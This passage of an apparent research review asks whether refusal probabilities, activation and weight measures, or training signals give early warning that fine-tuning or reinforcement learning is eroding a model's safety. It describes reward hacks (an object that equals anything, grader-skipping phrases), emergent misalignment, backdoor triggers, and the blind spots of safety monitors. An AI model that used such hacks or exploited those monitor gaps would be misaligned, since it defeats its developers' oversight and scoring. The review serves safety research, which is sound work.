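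Measurements taken once per epoch could not have shown whether refusal probabilities fell less than an epoch before refusals did. In the *GradShield* runs, an epoch of 100 examples would have taken about 13 steps at the paper's usual batch size of eight. A checkpoint after every epoch would have captured only one or two points during the switch from refusing to complying.

The safety tokens influence refusals. When Wang and colleagues added 5 to the logits of all 50 tokens in the base model, its attack success rate fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same to random tokens gave a rate of 35.0%. But blocking the 50 tokens completely raised the rate only to 41.5%, so the base model still responded safely to more than half of the prompts without using any of them. A fall in the average probability of these tokens could therefore partly reflect a change in style, especially when the list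 contains a comma and the model is learning to write solutions to mathematics problems.

Tian and colleagues report the largest measured fall in refusal probability. Before fine-tuning, the five models' probabilities of opening with a refusal on 48 harmful cybersecurity requests ranged from 0.52 to 0.92. After 600 steps on general harmful examples, they ranged from 0.03 to 0.07. The average attack success rate on the three sets of coding requests rose from 52% to 95%. Refusal probability clearly falls when the damage is severe, but comparing the start and end of training doesn't show whether it fell before the attack success rate rose.

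### Harm that begins after a refusal

In another experiment by Tian and colleagues, harmful responses became common while the probability of opening with a refusal was still high. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a different dataset, made up of harmful coding examples, and tested it on 110 harmful requests. They grouped the requests by the probability that the response would open with a refusal.

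| Refusal probability at the start of the response | Requests | Responses that began as a refusal and then turned harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 |

The model gave harmful content in 83 of the 110 responses, yet its refusal probability was still above 0.6 on 100 of the requests. A monitor set to raise an alarm when that probability fell below 0.5 would have raised none on nearly all of the requests. The refusal probability therefore gave no early warning, since it lagged behind the change in behaviour.

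The earlier formula for the probability of harm left out responses that begin with a refusal. Including them gives:

P(harm) = P(complying opening) × P(harm, given a complying opening) + P(refusing opening) × P(harm, given a refusing opening)

If a refusing opening has a probability of 0.9 and 69% of such responses turn harmful, as in the bottom row of the table, the last term alone is 0.62. Neither the refusal gap nor the refusal-opening probability measures this term. A judge that searches for refusal phrases would also miss these harmful responses, because they contain such phrases.

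A defence that Tian and colleagues tested shows the same weakness. They added training to keep the model's original probabilities at the first position and reinforce the first token of a refusal. The attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning was still 61.7% on average, compared with 23.1% when they instead reinforced every token of a complete refusal. A developer could detect this kind of damage by prefilling a refusal at each checkpoint and measuring how often the continuation is harmful.

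### What the gap can show before training

*GradShield* also uses the refusal gap to find dangerous training examples. Its method relies on gradients, which give the direction in the space of the model's weights that increases a quantity fastest. A training step moves the weights against the gradient of the loss on an example. If the gradient of the loss and the gradient of the gap point in similar directions, the step will also shrink the gap:

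change in gap ≈ −(learning rate) × (loss gradient, as adjusted by the optimiser) · (gap gradient)

The dot product is the example's harmfulness score. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a dot product of 1,000, one step lowers the gap by about 0.1. The approximation gets worse over many steps because the gradients shift as the model changes.

The gradient score identified harmful data well. After fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 98%. Removing the examples with high scores cut this to 1%. The method also worked on examples that do not look harmful but give the model a new, obedient identity. Training on these produced an average attack success rate of 75%. Filtering with Llama Guard, a model that detects harmful content, reduced it only to 53%, while filtering by the gradient score reduced it to 1%.

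One harmful request is enough to compute the gradient. Scores based on a single request correlated at 0.92 with the average of scores based on nine others. But the method stops working if the gradients come from a model that has already lost its refusals. When they came from such a checkpoint, models fine-tuned on the filtered data were still harmful.

A developer could therefore calculate, before training on a dataset, which way it is likely to push the gap. This would predict the data's effect rather than detect that a model has begun to drift. The prediction does not come early in the published procedure either, because the developer first fine-tunes on all the data and computes the scores only if the resulting model fails a safety test.

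### Fine-tuning on benign examples

Fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data often does little damage, so it can help find false alarms but can't measure lead time. In one run in *Safety Offset Learning*, Llama-3.2-3B trained for 1,000 steps on standard instructions and answers. Its final attack success rate was only 4%, and its average harmfulness score was 1.04 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The paper's main experiment uses harmless data that does cause damage. The researchers rewrote ordinary instructions to make the original model inclined to refuse them, searching for wording that raised the probability of the sentence "I can't fulfill that request." For example, a question about the difference between a computer virus and a worm became a question about "two malicious computer programs". They then trained the model to give the original harmless answers. The idea is that a model trained to answer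 harmless questions it would have refused may learn to refuse less in general. The paper calls this safety offset learning.

After 300 training steps on 1,000 such examples, 94% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to harmful prompts contained no refusal phrase, up from 1%. The average harmfulness score of its responses rose from 1.01 to 2.82. Training on openly harmful examples raised the score to 4.64, so the loss of refusal phrases greatly overstates how harmful the model trained on the first set had become. Lead time depends on which measure a tester uses, because refusal phrases can disappear well before most answers are seriously harmful.

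The original model's refusal probability on the training prompts gave some indication of the later damage from fine-tuning. The researchers made four versions of the same 100 training examples, keeping the answers identical but making the wording increasingly likely to trigger a refusal, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on each version. Refusal loss is the negative log-probability of the refusal sentence, averaged over its tokens, so a lower value means a refusal is more likely.

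| Refusal loss on the training prompts, before training | Training prompts refused, before training | Harmfulness score on harmful prompts, after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | 6% | 1.07 |
| 0.89 | 18% | 1.62 |
| 0.58 | 49% | 1.72 |
| 0.26 | 88% | 2.03 |

These losses correspond to probabilities of about 0.02% to 16% for the whole seven-token sentence. A useful warning score would give this order, though each row is a single training run.

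Another experiment shows why the same score would fail on other data. The researchers added alarming keywords to harmless instructions and varied the number and position of the keywords. These additions also made Llama-3.1-8B refuse many of the instructions.

| Keywords added to each instruction | Training prompts refused, before training | Attack success rate, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Four at the start | 100% | 17% |
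| Four at the end | 94% | 5% |
| Four scattered | 91% | 69% |
| One scattered | 33% | 11% |

Putting four keywords at the end of the instruction caused about as many initial refusals as scattering them through it, but scattering them did nearly 14 times as much damage. This is probably because a model can learn to ignore words in a fixed position without changing how it treats harmful requests. Across all nine combinations tested, the rank correlation between initial refusals and later attack success was only 0.10.

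In a fixed set of 1,000 examples, increasing the share of rewritten examples from 10% to 50% raised Llama-3.2-3B's attack success rate only from 11% to 15%. The rate then rose to 30% at a 70% share, 72% at 90%, and 94% at 100%. A probability score could be useful here if the model's probabilities were already shifting between 10% and 50%, while attack success was nearly flat. But the paper's curves track attack success and harmfulness, so they do not show whether the probability of refusing harmful requests changed first.

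Damage from benign data can also reverse. When the keywords were at the end of each instruction, Llama-3.2-3B became more compliant with harmful requests early in training but had mostly recovered by step 300. An alarm early in that run would have correctly predicted behaviour at the next few checkpoints but not in the final model. Anyone calculating lead time therefore has to specify whether behaviour must stay beyond its threshold or only cross it.

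### Reinforcement learning and full post-training

All the checkpoint comparisons above use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses. When the examples are harmful, early warning is hard because every step directly raises the probability of complying. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or coding problems may erode refusals more slowly, as a side effect, which would leave more time for a score to change before the model stops refusing.

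Goodfire's experiment with OLMo 2 1B, described earlier, comes closest to testing this. Amplifying the change in the model's logits revealed compliance after 5% of a reinforcement learning run, before ordinary sampling could easily detect it. This is better evidence of an early warning sign than any of the fine-tuning studies provide, but it covers only one request in one run. Because the result depends on amplification, it also does not show that a refusal-opening probability or a refusal gap would have given a warning at that point.

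A full post-training sequence combines several methods, so a developer would need a score that means the same thing under each of them. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which develops one of the weight-based measures described below, leaves reinforcement learning and multi-stage post-training to future work.

### Looking inside the model

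Researchers have also followed the loss of refusals through a model's activations and weights. It may seem that changes inside the model should be visible before changes in its output, but the refusal gap is already a reading of the model's final activations:

gap(x) = (u_I − u_Sure) · h(x)

Here h(x) is the last activation before the response begins, after the model's usual rescaling, and u_I and u_Sure are the weights that turn it into the logits for "I" and "Sure". Both kinds of measure come from the same forward pass, so an internal measure does not necessarily give an earlier warning. It could if it were less noisy, or if it detected changes that did not yet affect the next token. None of the studies below compares the timing of an internal measure with that of an output probability in its main results, so they do not show that internal measures give an earlier warning.

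Some internal measures hardly change after harmful fine-tuning. Tian and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless requests using a model's activations. After harmful fine-tuning, 97 to 98% of attacks on the three models they examined succeeded, but the classifiers for the later layers still had an AUC above 0.97. The models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless requests but no longer acted on it, so a monitor that watched for this information to disappear would not have raised an alarm.

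They also identified neurons associated with recognising harm and found that 44 to 55% of them became less active after harmful fine-tuning. Random changes would make about half of them less active, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

Measures of the refusal direction are more responsive. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, represent refusal by several directions instead of one, which together form a small subspace of the model's activations. They measured how strongly harmful requests activated the original subspace, and how far the subspace itself had turned:

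drift = 1 − (overlap between the original and current subspaces)

For a single direction, the overlap is the cosine of the angle between its old and new positions. A 30-degree turn gives a drift of 0.13, and a 90-degree turn gives a drift of 1.

Asif and Amiri fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just ten harmful examples. Throughout training, activation of the original subspace fell steadily and drift rose, while the attack success rate increased. They say the internal changes "closely track" the attack success rate, which again means that they changed at the same time.

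Their measure of interference might be a better early signal. It is the share of a training update's effect on the activations that lies within the refusal subspace, so, like the gradient score in *GradShield*, it describes what the next step will do rather than the damage so far. It rose sharply during the run, but determining whether it rose before the refusal gap fell would require both measures at the same checkpoints.

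The distance between harmful and harmless requests in a model's activations is a less reliable guide. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, measured it along the line joining the averages of the two groups:

separation = (harmful average − harmless average) / pooled standard deviation

Across 14 finished models, those with greater separation tended to comply less on 20 harmful prompts (correlation −0.546), but the rank correlation of −0.423 was not statistically significant. One modified Llama model complied 97% of the time despite a separation of 5.45, well above Messenger's pass mark of 3.5. Fine-tuning had changed its behavior without changing this part of its activations. The estimates were also imprecise, with a typical 95% confidence interval 3.4 units wide, more than twice the distance between the pass mark and the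 cut-off for a critical warning. A small decline between checkpoints would be very hard to distinguish from noise.

A score based on weights does not require running the model at all. Bao and colleagues subtract the original weights from those of a fine-tuned checkpoint and compare the difference with reference updates from models trained on known data. They approximate the new update as a mixture:

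update ≈ a × (average harmful update) + b × (average harmless update)

score = a / (a + b)

If a is 0.3 and b is 0.9, the score is 0.25. The harmless reference combines models trained to refuse harmful requests with models trained on ordinary tasks. Four to eight reference runs of each kind gave scores close to those from the full set of 16.

The score closely tracked the share of harmful examples in the training data, with rank correlations between 0.986 and 0.992 in four models. It also had rank correlations of 0.716 to 0.931 with the attack success rate, measured with four jailbreak methods on 300 checkpoints from five stages of training. But those checkpoints came from runs on harmful, harmless and refusal data. A score that reflected only the type of training data would correlate with attack success across such a mixture, even if it did not predict when refusals would fail within a run.

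If the whole update were a hundred times smaller, a and b would be 0.003 and 0.009, and the score would still be 0.25. The score could therefore reveal harmful training after a few steps, when the weights have barely moved and the model still refuses everything it did before. For the same reason, it doesn't show whether the change is large enough to matter. A monitor would also need to track the size of the update, and past runs would still be needed to determine what size is dangerous.

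The reference runs also limit what the score can detect. Bao and colleagues tested it on models trained to produce toxic text only when a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. Its AUC for detecting these models was 0.232, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Adding reference models with the same kind of trigger raised the AUC to 0.721.

*DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of models differing internally before they differ in behaviour. The researchers took two copies of Qwen1.5 at each of three sizes, trained one copy on 1,000 harmful examples, and then gave both the same safety training. Afterwards, both copies had attack success rates close to zero. When the researchers then trained both on the same new harmful examples, attack success initially rose faster in the copy that had been trained on harmful examples before.

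The copies also differed internally before that final round of training. Yang and colleagues translated activations from the middle and later layers into lists of 20 likely words and had a judge count the words that named a relevant harmful goal or method. At all three sizes, lists from the copies with a harmful history contained more such words on average, by at most 0.106 words per list, or about one extra word in every nine lists.

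This internal measure differed between models that the attack success rate could not tell apart, and the difference corresponded to how quickly they later lost their refusals. Li and Liu found that two models with attack success rates near zero can also have very different refusal gaps. If the copies with a harmful history had a smaller gap, measuring it might have given the same warning with a single forward pass per request.

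## Can an early signal predict what further training will produce?

The fine-tuning studies in the last section mostly tracked a score and a model's refusals at the same time. It is harder to predict later behaviour from a measurement taken early in training or before it starts. The closest tests of such prediction concern reward hacking and emergent misalignment, two other ways training can make a model behave worse.

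### How similar are these failures to lost refusals?

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. A model asked to write a sorting function might return an object that counts as equal to anything, which passes every test without sorting. Like compliance with harmful requests in a safety-trained model, hacking often starts out rare and becomes common with further training. But reinforcement learning directly rewards every successful hack, whereas it usually erodes refusals only as a side effect.

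Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or reckless medical advice. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, asked models to finish the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 described ending the friendship, but after training on insecure code it described threatening the person with a gun.

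Emergent misalignment is a side effect of training, as lost refusals often are, but it shows up in responses to harmless prompts. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also ran a standard test of harmful requests on their misaligned models. They found little effect and concluded that emergent misalignment leaves responses to harmful requests largely unchanged. A signal that predicts emergent misalignment may therefore not predict the loss of refusals.

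### A trend that predicted cheating

In 2026, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested whether importance sampling could reveal early in training which kinds of cheating a model would learn. The researchers used about 1,200 coding problems, each with a deliberately flawed grading program. One grader skipped its tests if the submitted code contained a certain phrase, and another left the right answers where the code could read them. Each problem included a hint about its flaw, and a second, secure grader checked whether a solution was genuine.

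They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight reasoning model, on examples of 14 types of exploit and tested it on 10 other types. They chose supervised training over reinforcement learning because it let them run more experiments and gave a more predictable learning curve. They had also struggled to produce hacking with reinforcement learning in earlier work, which EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes.

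To get samples that contain cheating but still look natural to the model, the researchers used a method called reasoning interpolation, which has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model, the donor, on exploits with no reasoning before them.
2. Have the donor reason before it answers. It still cheated about 34% of the time, and its reasoning usually showed that it intended to.
3. Prefill the original model's reasoning with the first words of the donor's reasoning, let the model continue, and record how often it cheats.

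Each success then gets the usual importance-sampling weight, based on the prefilled words alone. The donor wasn't trained on the reasoning itself, so its reasoning stayed fairly natural. At the first checkpoint, the average log-probability of its first five words was −15.8, or about one in 7 million. For reasoning written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was −28.8, or about one in 3 trillion. The donor's words also led to cheating more often than Sonnet's, 4.1% of the time compared with 0.5%.

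The researchers compared the estimates with plain sampling, using 64 responses per problem at the first five checkpoints and three at the later ones.

| Training step | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

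Over the first 15 steps, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. Between steps 6 and 15, the estimate fell about a thousandfold while the measured rate rose by half, so a developer who saw only the estimates at those two steps would have concluded that the risk was falling. The later estimates above 100% are impossible as probabilities, but they can occur because a few responses with very large weights can dominate the average.

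The method looked for exploits by prefilling reasoning that aimed at cheating from the start, but three of the four exploits at step 6 contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" anywhere in their reasoning. The same was true of 62.5% of the 56 exploits at step 15 and 16.7% of the 192 at step 44. EleutherAI describes the early ones as looking "accidental", because ordinary reasoning happened to end in code that exploited the flaw. This is an example of the problem described earlier, in which the proposal rarely takes the route that produces most of the harm.

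A similar problem could affect refusals. A model might first comply because it mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, and only later because it has become willing to help with harm. A proposal built to produce willing compliance would then miss the earliest failures.

### What the perfect score means

The trend in the estimates was informative, even though the estimates were far from the true rates. For each exploit type, the researchers fitted a line to the estimates from the first two or three checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the model would ever exploit that type more than 10% of the time. They made 16 predictions, and the correct answer was yes for six and no for ten. They also tested the procedure with other prefilled reasoning, and with the log-probability of example exploits placed directly after the problem.

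| Score whose trend was used | AUC, first two checkpoints | AUC, first three checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, reasoning from the related donor | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Importance sampling, reasoning from an unrelated donor | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Importance sampling, reasoning written by Claude | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Log-probability of example exploits | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The last row is most relevant to the scores in the earlier sections, because the log-probability of an example exploit is a target-string log-probability. The trend in this log-probability predicted no better than chance. Part of the reason may be that the researchers left out the reasoning GPT-OSS normally writes first, so they measured how likely it is to write the exploit directly, which it hardly ever does. The score also covers only one wording of each exploit. The result is a reason for caution about fixed target strings,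 especially for reasoning models, but it doesn't show whether a refusal gap or a refusal-opening probability would predict better.

EleutherAI calls the prediction task too easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from a control model that had trained on ordinary coding and mathematics data and never learned to cheat, and the other two came from the model trained on exploits. The method could therefore do well just by distinguishing the two models.

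Six positive and ten negative cases make 60 pairs, and AUC is the share of pairs that a score orders correctly. In 48 of the pairs, the negative case comes from the control model. A score that separated the two models perfectly but ranked the exploit types within the exploit-trained model at random would order all 48 pairs correctly and, on average, half of the other 12. That gives 54 out of 60, or an AUC of 0.90, the same as the method achieved with two checkpoints.

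The AUC of 1.00 is stronger evidence, since the method also had to rank the two unlearned exploit types below the six learned ones. A random order would do this one time in 28. That is encouraging, but the result depends on two unlearned types from one training run. The researchers also chose the 10% threshold arbitrarily and tried no others.

Plain sampling compared well with importance sampling for some exploits, and the measured rate across all types had already risen tenfold by step 6. But for four of the more complicated types, plain sampling found nothing before step 25, while importance sampling gave small, noisy estimates that were above zero from the start. Importance sampling could add the most for types like these, if the trend in its estimates holds up in a single reinforcement learning run where some exploits become common and others don't.

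### Does a higher starting rate mean earlier trouble?

If reinforcement learning amplifies what a model already does, common hacks should take over sooner than rare ones. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI training company Prime Intellect, describes a small test of this prediction. The researchers asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for including a particular word. They ran a separate experiment for each word.

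| Secretly rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half of stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Rarer words took longer to rise, but even the rarest became more frequent. "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100 and was still rising. All the percentages in the table match whole numbers of stories out of 640. If that was the sample size, "Tuesday" appeared in one story at the start and "copper" in two, so their starting rates are imprecise.

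The starting rate was a much less useful predictor when other parts of the training changed. In another experiment, the secret word was always "silver", but the researchers varied how they scored the visible task. The word took between 38 and 77 steps to appear in half of the responses. It spread fastest when the visible task was nearly impossible, probably because the secret reward was then the only one the model could improve on.

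Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied the same question with 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They tested two kinds of flaw, one that let a model write its own test function and one that let it pass by memorising the answers to a few visible tests. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step where at least half of the sampled responses were hacks.

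The initial hacking rate did not determine the onset. Some models that hacked more at first took much longer to reach the threshold than models that had hardly hacked. The same model could also reach it at very different times, depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of responses sampled per problem.

A starting probability is not enough to predict how soon a behavior will become common. Suppose one model starts with a hacking rate of 0.25%, a log-odds of about −6, and training raises its log-odds by 0.05 per step. It reaches 50%, a log-odds of zero, after 120 steps. A second model starts at 1.8%, a log-odds of −4, but its log-odds rise by only 0.02 per step, so it takes 200 steps. The same reasoning applies to the refusal gap, which is also a log-odds. The gap measures how far a model is from complying, but a developer also needs to know how fast it is shrinking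 and whether the next stage of training will change that speed.

The number of responses sampled per problem can affect how quickly hacking emerges, because a model has to produce a hack before training can reward it. If a hack has a 0.1% probability per response, the chance of seeing at least one is 1.6% with 16 responses and 6.2% with 64. In the experiments, sampling more responses per problem could make hacking start earlier.

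### Simulating a run before it starts

Deng and colleagues built a simulator, also called SimHack, that forecasts the onset from the whole training recipe. For every training problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other response. It stores these as log-odds, and at each simulated step it samples some responses and updates the log-odds according to which ones would have earned a reward:

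change in log-odds = step size × (A × shift so far + b)

Here A describes how existing tendencies grow or shrink, and b describes new pressure, including pressure that spreads from one problem to others. The researchers fit both to real training runs. The full version also smooths the changes over several steps.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict the median onset for eight unseen recipes on the larger one. The predictions were off by 11.3%, and their rank correlation with the true order of the recipes was 0.85. Estimates from five real runs of each recipe were less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because repeated runs of one recipe vary a lot by chance and five give only a rough median.

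They also used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the training problems. In real runs, these delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orderings. The forecasts were therefore good enough to guide the choice of ordering, which is harder to achieve than a high correlation.

This is the best evidence here that researchers can predict when training will produce a behaviour. But the forecast came from past runs on the same pool of problems, in which the flaws were known and a detector could count the hacks. Like the forecasting method of Patel and colleagues, a version for refusals would need past cases with the harmful probability already measured. It would also have to work for side effects that training does not reward.

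The most common early failure also did not always remain the most common. When models could see some of the tests, ordinary wrong answers that happened to pass were fairly common at first and memorised answers were much rarer, but memorised answers eventually dominated.

### What a model can work out about its grader

Another possible early signal is whether a model can recognise a flaw before regularly exploiting it. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests and kept a complete set to check the results. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a solution and asked whether it was correct, whether the incomplete tests would accept it, and what flaw it might exploit. Two other language models rated each answer from 0 to 5.

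In the main run, the share of solutions that passed the incomplete tests rose to 86%. The share that passed the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100, then fell to 12%. Most of the hacking appeared in the last 60 steps. Scores on all three questions rose before the hacking rate crossed the threshold for sustained hacking. The score for judging correctness rose first, followed by the score for predicting whether a solution would pass the tests, and then the score for explaining the flaw. Checkpoints with high scores but little visible hacking tended to be followed by heavy hacking later in training.

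Beigi and colleagues also switched some models to the complete tests partway through training. Overt hacking fell, but the scores stayed high. Hacking quickly returned when the incomplete tests were restored, so the scores reflected something that a count of hacks would not have shown.

This looks more like an early warning than anything in the refusal studies, but two details limit it. The first is that occasional hacks came well before the threshold, so the warning came before hacking was frequent but not before it began. In one example, a model at step 40 used the object that equals everything and thought its solution was correct. By step 140, it wrote that the solution was wrong but would pass. EleutherAI saw a similar change from accidental to deliberate exploits.

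The other is that if hacking emerges late in most runs, anything that rises steadily with training will appear to predict it, including the step number. A monitor that predicts later hacking better than the current hacking rate does is useful, but it should also outperform the step number.

### Accurate detection with almost no warning

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, measured lead time directly, for emergent misalignment. They began with seven traits, such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each one, they found a direction in the original model's activations, much as Angell and colleagues did for refusal, by comparing instructions that expressed the trait with others that contradicted it. At every checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the model had moved along each direction:

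drift along a trait = (current average activation − original average activation) · trait direction

They then trained a predictor for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the seven drift values to estimate the share of misaligned responses. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if that share was above 6%. They trained the predictors on fine-tuning runs from four datasets and tested them on 36 runs from three others, with 13 checkpoints per run.

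On the 468 test checkpoints, the predictor had an AUC of 0.989. It missed four of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged five of the 251 safe ones. A predictor based on training loss missed 47.0% of the dangerous checkpoints, and one based on seven random directions missed 43.9%.

But the alarm gave almost no advance warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, it came before the first dangerous checkpoint four times, at that checkpoint 16 times and after it four times. The average lead time was 0.4 training steps, and the median was zero. Checkpoints were 10 steps apart, so the average amounts to a total gain of one checkpoint across all 24 runs.

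The few early alarms were also concentrated in one dataset, risky financial advice, where the average lead was 10 steps for Llama, 3.3 for Qwen and zero for Mistral and Gemma. These figures imply that the alarm was an average of 2.5 steps late on the other dangerous dataset, which contained subtle misinformation.

The two results differ largely because the researchers trained the predictor to estimate misalignment at the current checkpoint. A predictor that did this perfectly would give no advance warning. Suppose a run has 13 checkpoints, 10 steps apart, and becomes dangerous at the seventh. A monitor that first raises the alarm at the seventh gets a perfect score but gives no warning. A monitor that first raises it at the fifth gives 20 steps of warning, but if each checkpoint is scored separately, it has two false alarms among six safe checkpoints, a rate of 33%.

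In the test, all five false alarms came from runs that crossed the threshold soon afterwards, and none came from the 12 runs that stayed safe. A developer would probably have welcomed those five alarms. To build a monitor that gives early warning, researchers would have to train it to predict misalignment some number of steps ahead and score it on those predictions.

The checkpoint at which misalignment crosses the 6% threshold is uncertain because the researchers sampled only one response to each of 72 questions per checkpoint. Five misaligned responses were enough to cross the threshold. A model with a true rate of 8% would give four or fewer about 31% of the time, and the checkpoint would be labeled safe. A lead or lag of one checkpoint could therefore easily be noise.

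Nghiem and colleagues recommend using the monitor to decide, with little compute, when to run a full behavioural test. It suits that purpose well because, once calibrated, it needs no generated text or judge. But calibration does not always transfer to other models. The same approach, calibrated on the four smaller models, missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Recalibrating it on the larger model reduced the miss rate to 16.4%.

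### Stopping before misalignment appears

A developer could also use progress on the intended task as the warning and stop training when the model has learned it. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this idea on 12 open-weight models and GPT-4o, all fine-tuned to write insecure code. They saved checkpoints of the open models at regular intervals and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code.

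Seven combinations of model and random seed became misaligned. At their last safe checkpoints, they had learned an average of 93% of the task, and five of the seven had learned at least 90%. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 was still aligned at step 8 of 40, when it had learned 93.3% of the task. Stopping training at 90% of task performance would have avoided misalignment in most of these runs.

The same rule would have failed for reckless medical advice. All 12 models trained on it became misaligned before learning 90% of the task, at an average of 38.6% of task progress. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest this is because bad medical advice is much closer to the harms their test measures. If so, a developer cannot assume that task learning and misalignment will occur in the same order in different kinds of training.

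The choice of safety measure matters too. The researchers also tracked truthfulness on a standard set of questions. In the insecure-code runs, 13 combinations of model and seed became less truthful, seven became misaligned on the main test, and only five did both. A monitor for one failure can therefore miss another, and these results give no evidence that a refusal score would detect either.

The researchers identified the last safe checkpoint afterwards, using test results from every checkpoint, which is not the same as predicting danger. They counted a checkpoint as safe if 720 sampled completions showed no statistically significant difference, so a small shift could already have begun. Their experiments show that there is often time to stop, but a developer would still need a signal to know when to do so.

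### Would smaller models have given a warning?

Schreiber and Goldstein's results are also relevant to forecasts from one model size to another. For insecure code, misalignment increased with size (a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models). Among the open-weight models, misalignment appeared in both runs only in Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which have 235 and 671 billion parameters. Three others, including the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, showed it in one of two runs, and the remaining seven, with up to 120 billion parameters, never did.

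Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Dickson and colleagues (2025) found the opposite tendency among models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, although it was not statistically significant. A developer who had tested only models of this size and extrapolated the trend would have expected larger models to be safer.

Both studies measured behaviour, so token probabilities in the smaller models may already have been changing. The training data also made a large difference. When models were trained on medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. A forecast based on the medical data would have predicted the direction correctly.

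### Signals in the training process

Some candidate warnings come from training itself and require no test prompts. One is the gradient norm, which measures how strongly each batch of examples pulls on the model's weights. Training software often records it already. Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that during fine-tuning that produces emergent misalignment, this norm peaked before the model's behaviour changed, as an early warning must.

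A peak could have many causes, though. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Arnold and Lörch also found that changes in alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in the model's behaviour, and that alignment worsened last, after style and persona had changed. A signal that responds to the whole change would mostly reflect the other 97%, so it could also peak during harmless training.

Rao and colleagues found no reliable peak in the gradient norm when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again. They saw one clear spike, near step 200, but considered it spurious. They also tracked sudden turns in the direction of the weight changes, which earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment. They found a turn in the first phase but not in the later ones, and the turns did not consistently match changes in behaviour.

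Rao and colleagues nearly made a false prediction from the model's behaviour because of a difference in the training data. After a short period of training on safe advice, the model seemed to resist becoming misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the risky advice misaligned the model a second time.

Training loss, which falls as a model learns its examples, has given mixed results as an early signal. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually increased as loss fell. Yet loss was one of the weakest predictors in the test by Nghiem and colleagues. The two findings are compatible because loss falls during ordinary fine-tuning whether or not the data is harmful.

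Measurements taken before training can partly predict where misalignment will appear. Zhang and colleagues recorded the activations of two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on a set of test questions before any narrow fine-tuning, and used them to predict how harmless the answers to each question would be afterwards. These predictions explained 20 to 50% of the variation between questions. A developer could use such predictions to choose which questions to test most often during training, but they do not show at which step the answers will change.

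## When does the signal mislead, and how should a monitor be tested?

A refusal score can fall because the model declines in a new way, and it can stay high while harmful answers become more common. Most of these errors can be partly corrected, usually with an extra measurement that takes more compute than the score. Whether the score is still useful depends on how it performs over complete training runs, including runs where nothing goes wrong.

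### How well do opening words match refusals?

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) checked how often a single opening token coincides with a refusal. They asked two models thousands of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, eight or ten times each. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot". The last column of the table is derived from their counts.

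| Model | Opening token | Refusals that begin with it | Other responses that begin with it | Share of responses with this opening that are refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | "I" | 99.5% | 1.7% | about 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | "I" or "As" | 94.4% | 0.8% | about 60% |

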